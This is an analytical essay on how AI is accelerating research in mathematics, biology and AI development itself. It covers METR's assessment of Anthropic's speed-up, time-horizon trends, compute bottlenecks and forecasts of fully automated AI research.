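The burst of results in 2026 may partly reflect a backlog of unsolved problems. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, and the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude disproved in July, was 87. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares what AI companies are doing to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable but leaves the landscape barren. As in the apple-picking model, a new AI can quickly use up the problems within its reach.

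Suppose a field has 2,000 open problems, mathematicians pose 100 new ones a year, and AI can solve 60% of each. AI solves 1,200 old problems almost at once, but after that only 60 new ones a year. If a better model can solve 80%, it solves another 400 old problems, and the yearly number rises to 80. Even a perfect model would eventually solve just 100 a year, because it could not solve problems faster than people posed them.

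There are two ways around this limit. Solved problems may suggest new ones, as when Alpöge's method also proved a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis and led him to expect a proof of a still broader one. AI could also learn to pose good problems itself. It can easily generate endless true statements, but deciding which are worth proving is one of the main tasks left to people.

The speed of recent progress shows that the range of problems AI can solve is still growing. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis came only 45 days before the proof of the full one. But a year in which many old problems become solvable at once can't show how fast mathematics will advance when few old problems remain. A better indicator would be the number of important problems that mathematicians pose and AI solves within the same few years. If that number kept growing after AI had solved most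 of the old problems, that would be good evidence of a lasting gain.

### How well the models predict the differences

The sizes of AI's effects on the three fields follow the order that the task models predict. AI has changed mathematics most, has helped basic protein research moderately, and has had no measurable effect so far on early drug research aimed at newly predicted proteins. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) provides a rough scale for such comparisons. It scores 120 papers from before 2020 in each of 30 fields, giving 0 to papers that required no laboratory, field or clinical work, 1 to those that consisted of such work, and ½ to those that mixed it with other work. The average score is 0 in algebra and theoretical computer science and above 0.9 in organic chemistry.

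If these scores measured the human-only share of tasks, the human limit on research in organic chemistry at σ = 1/2 would be about 1.2 times the present level (1/0.9²), even with unlimited AI labour. Algebra would have no limit. The scores probably overstate the human-only share in experimental fields, because a paper based on laboratory work also involves reading, planning and analysis. They may understate it in algebra, where people need no laboratory but still spend time choosing problems and understanding proofs.

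Three fields are also too few for a firm conclusion, especially since AlphaFold2 is a specialised model from 2020 and the mathematical results come from much more capable general models. The studies measure different things, so a count of papers about proteins can't be compared directly with a list of solved problems.

Fourie's own test compares many fields over the same period. In his model, AI first makes research teams larger, because cheaper work lets a laboratory take on more projects, and later makes them smaller, because AI does the members' work. In a field that needs no physical work, teams start to shrink when AI does about 91% of the tasks. Through 2025, he finds no clear difference in team size between fields more and less exposed to AI. This is only weak evidence against the models, because few scientists had started using AI agents by then.

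He expects teams in algebra and theoretical computer science to start shrinking around 2028, if researchers in those fields adopt AI almost completely. If the number of authors per paper fell in those fields but not in chemistry, that would be better evidence than the present comparison that the human-only share determines how far AI changes a field. It would not show that discovery had sped up, because smaller teams could be producing the same results at lower cost.

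## Evidence from AI research itself

A lasting gain should be easiest to find in AI research. Researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, so few tasks have to wait for patients or mice. A new AI model can also help build its successor, which a new drug seldom does. Cunningham and Shetty describe some early cases. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, sped up a key piece of the Gemini models' training software by 23%, and a scheduling rule it found freed 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model faster. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut training time by about 11%.

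A one-time speed-up should also fade quickly in AI research. In the first worked example, research input grew by 3% a year, and a one-time speed-up took 14 years to fade by half. The number of researchers at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and at that rate a one-time speed-up would fade by half in six months. A few years of data could therefore be enough to tell whether AI speeds up AI research lastingly or only once, while the same question would take decades to answer for the whole economy.

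### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a small team at Anthropic, which put in roughly as many hours as two or three full-time employees would. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

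The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but hasn't released. METR concludes that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes METR as adding that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

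Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The figure for all developers may be lower because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

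METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, so if the pace has exactly doubled, without that help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data and research breakthroughs may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has continued. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes fully independent contributions.

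In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR's first trial of programmers is another reason for caution, because participants believed AI made them faster when it made them slower.

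Counts of code are less subjective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have at least doubled what each researcher achieves if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. The two-task formula gives a similar result. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and σ is 1/2, eight times as much code raises research output 1.8-fold when nobody changes tasks and 2.7-fold when people move from coding to other work. Both figures are too high if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

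Outsiders can't check most of this, so accepting the 80% figure means trusting METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

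### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant but below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

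METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the speed-up threshold in Anthropic's policy. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current models. The policy allows this because it counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

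### A single step or a rising trend

The idea production function shows how a one-time gain would look in this field. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at 0.86 a year in continuous terms, which is the 2.4-fold growth mentioned above. If λ is 1 and AI progress was steady before, a one-time doubling of research productivity changes the pace of progress, relative to the old pace, to

pace = 1/(1 − ½ e^(−0.86t))

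After one year the pace is 1.27 times the old one, and after two years 1.10 times. The average over the first year is 1.5, at the bottom of METR's confidence interval. To produce the measured average of 1.9, a single jump in October 2025 would have had to triple research productivity. Alternatively, AI's contribution could have built up steadily, multiplying research input 5.7-fold over the year. The table shows the pace in each case, and what happens if the build-up stops after a year:

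| Months after October 2025 | One jump that triples research productivity | AI's contribution keeps growing 5.7-fold a year | The same growth, but only for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

All three histories have the same average pace over the first year, but only the middle one is a lasting gain. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI would have to multiply research input by a further factor of 2.4 every year, on top of staff growth. These figures assume that staff numbers were a good measure of research input before AI, and that a point on the index always represents the same percentage improvement. If research input grew more slowly than staff, a one-time gain would take longer to fade.

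There are some signs that the speed-up is growing. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time, and the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff doubled within a few months. *My picture of the present in AI*, by an outside observer, estimates that engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 some months later. These are all judgments, and none measures the pace of progress within the year.

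AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, with earlier models. On three of four measures, the reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, while the fourth showed no acceleration. New training methods arrived at about the same time and probably explain much of these gains. If some of Anthropic's recent progress also comes from a new method, it could slow once researchers have made the easy improvements to that method.

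Time horizons give a less dramatic picture than the index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of public models doubles about every 110 days (3.6 months). METR's earlier estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161. The new estimate is only about 20% faster, and the difference could be chance. These figures exclude the unreleased models that contribute to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The figures do count against an early slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, sketched a path on which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of the year, and that hasn't happened.

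METR points out that benchmark trends can show an acceleration only after it has happened. Crediting that acceleration to AI also requires separate estimates of human effort and computing power. The most useful data would be the pace of progress over the next year or two, published with staff numbers and the computing power used for experiments. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others a model from six months earlier. If the newer model's advantage kept growing with each generation, AI's contribution would be building up.

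### How much of the work AI does

The most direct way to measure the AI task share is to list the tasks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) sorts Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories. It weights each category by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has automated it.

The published survey results give only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain or check the ratings. The results also depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose coding takes half of staff time, and AI then takes over all of it but no other work. Under the original weights, AI does half the work, but if the weights follow current staff time, coding drops out and AI appears to do nothing. A series of such surveys would need fixed weights to show whether the human-only share is shrinking steadily.

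Time horizons offer an indirect measure. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that poor judgment was the main weakness of the agents they tested.

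### From time horizons to a task share

In Tadepalli's model, AI can do all research tasks shorter than its time horizon and no others, so the AI task share is the fraction of working hours that goes into those tasks. Using 96 tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing, he estimates that the amount of work in tasks above a given length falls by 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates 60% of the work that people still do.

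If the doubling time were 131 days, the human-only share would halve every 100 days and fall by 92% in a year. With METR's latest figure of 110 days, it would fall by 95%. Either decline is hard to reconcile with a company whose staff say AI mostly assists.

One possible reason is that METR chose the 96 tasks to test AI rather than sampling them from real research, and a different mix would give a different result. At the bottom of the range Tadepalli considers, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unlike real work in that a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

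Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since 2023 happened in this easier range.

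The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Tadepalli's calculation uses the horizons' growth rate and not their length, so errors in the length have little effect on it.

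The assumption of a sharp cut-off is more doubtful. In OpenAI's internal figures for March to October 2026, agents' failures on tasks of two to eight hours fell at a pace that would halve them every 14 to 17 months, not every 100 days. Yet the same figures are consistent with a fast-growing horizon. If the odds of success on longer tasks fall with length as they did in October, agents had the same success rate in October on tasks five to seven times as long as those in March, so the horizon doubled about every three months. The horizon can therefore grow very fast while agents still fail many tasks well short of it, which people then have to do.

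### Whether AI research could accelerate by itself

Tadepalli uses the task share to test whether AI research meets his two conditions for accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and computers. He counts how many times the human limit and the amount of AI labour double with each doubling of cumulative research, and both numbers must exceed 1. For the human limit, the calculation is

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45 (before rounding)

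The first number comes from the distribution of task lengths. The second is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power, and 1.93 is the horizon's continuous yearly growth rate. The denominator contains σ, set at 0.61, and the growth of research staff. For AI labour, the calculation is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of staff, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

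Using METR's latest doubling time would raise 3.45 to about 4.1, but the conclusion would stay the same because the outcome depends on the smaller of the two numbers. The conclusion could change if the human-only share declined more slowly. If the share fell only as fast as OpenAI's failure rates, 3.45 would become 0.7 or 0.8, and AI research could not sustain its own acceleration however efficient AI became. Failure rates on tasks of a few hours are an imperfect stand-in for the human-only share, but the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on how horizons are converted into a task share.

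Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, which would lead to very different conclusions on their own:

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doublings of AI labour per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Running models to a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
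| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate in the top row is the most relevant, because it measures the cost of running AI. For the estimate in the bottom row, researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Tadepalli asks what would happen if the number of computers stopped growing. If most new methods only help at a larger scale, efficiency would then improve much more slowly than it has.

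To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but knowing the true growth rate of time horizons, the most widely discussed number in this debate, would remove almost none.

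A value of 1.07 would also mean a very gradual explosion. By Eth and Davidson's formula, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the whole series would take 11 years. At 1.36, each doubling would take 17% less time and the series would take about three years.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers determines how much a shortage of computing power would hold back research.

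Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline specification, the two are good substitutes. But in a second specification, which accounts for the growing size of the best models, they are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power.

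The same history can support both a high and a low estimate of the elasticity, as a simplified example shows. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Demand has risen much more than the price has fallen, which gives an elasticity of 2. But suppose training the best models also takes 100 times as much computing power as before, and experiments are informative only at close to that scale. Each researcher then runs the same number of useful experiments as before, even though each one costs ten times as much relative to salaries. The number of experiments hasn't responded to the price, so the elasticity is 0.

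The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models, which supports the baseline. A large share of past gains depended on scale, which supports the alternative. Both findings can be true because some discoveries carry over from small models to large ones and others don't.

Davidson (2026) draws on METR's estimate in *Updates from METR report* to argue that if extra AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, computing power can't be as strong a bottleneck as some economists believe. The calculation above supports this. If AI had to triple research input while computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, then at σ = 1/2 computing power can have had a weight of at most one third in research. However, AI may also have designed experiments that need less computing power, and the details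 of Anthropic's computing power are redacted.

Davidson says computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he considers the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

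### Forecasts of full automation

On November 10, 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributing forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company. If better AI speeds up AI research, each new generation should take less time to develop than the last, and AI should take over the remaining human tasks faster.

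If the time horizon METR measures for public models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise from 27 hours to about seven working weeks by late 2027, and to nearly a year and a half of work by late 2028. AI could therefore replace the best researchers in 2027 only if the trend accelerated further, unreleased models were much stronger than public ones, or AI could divide the research into tasks of a few weeks. It would also need better judgment, which time horizons barely measure.

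Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Based on OpenAI's internal success rates for October, its agents' time horizon on the company's own research tasks was roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. A constant tenfold gap would push the forecast dates back by only about a year, because horizons grow about tenfold per year. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied.

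Four months of data from one company can't establish a slower trend, and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Sceptical forecasts have also been too low recently. thezvi points out that METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.
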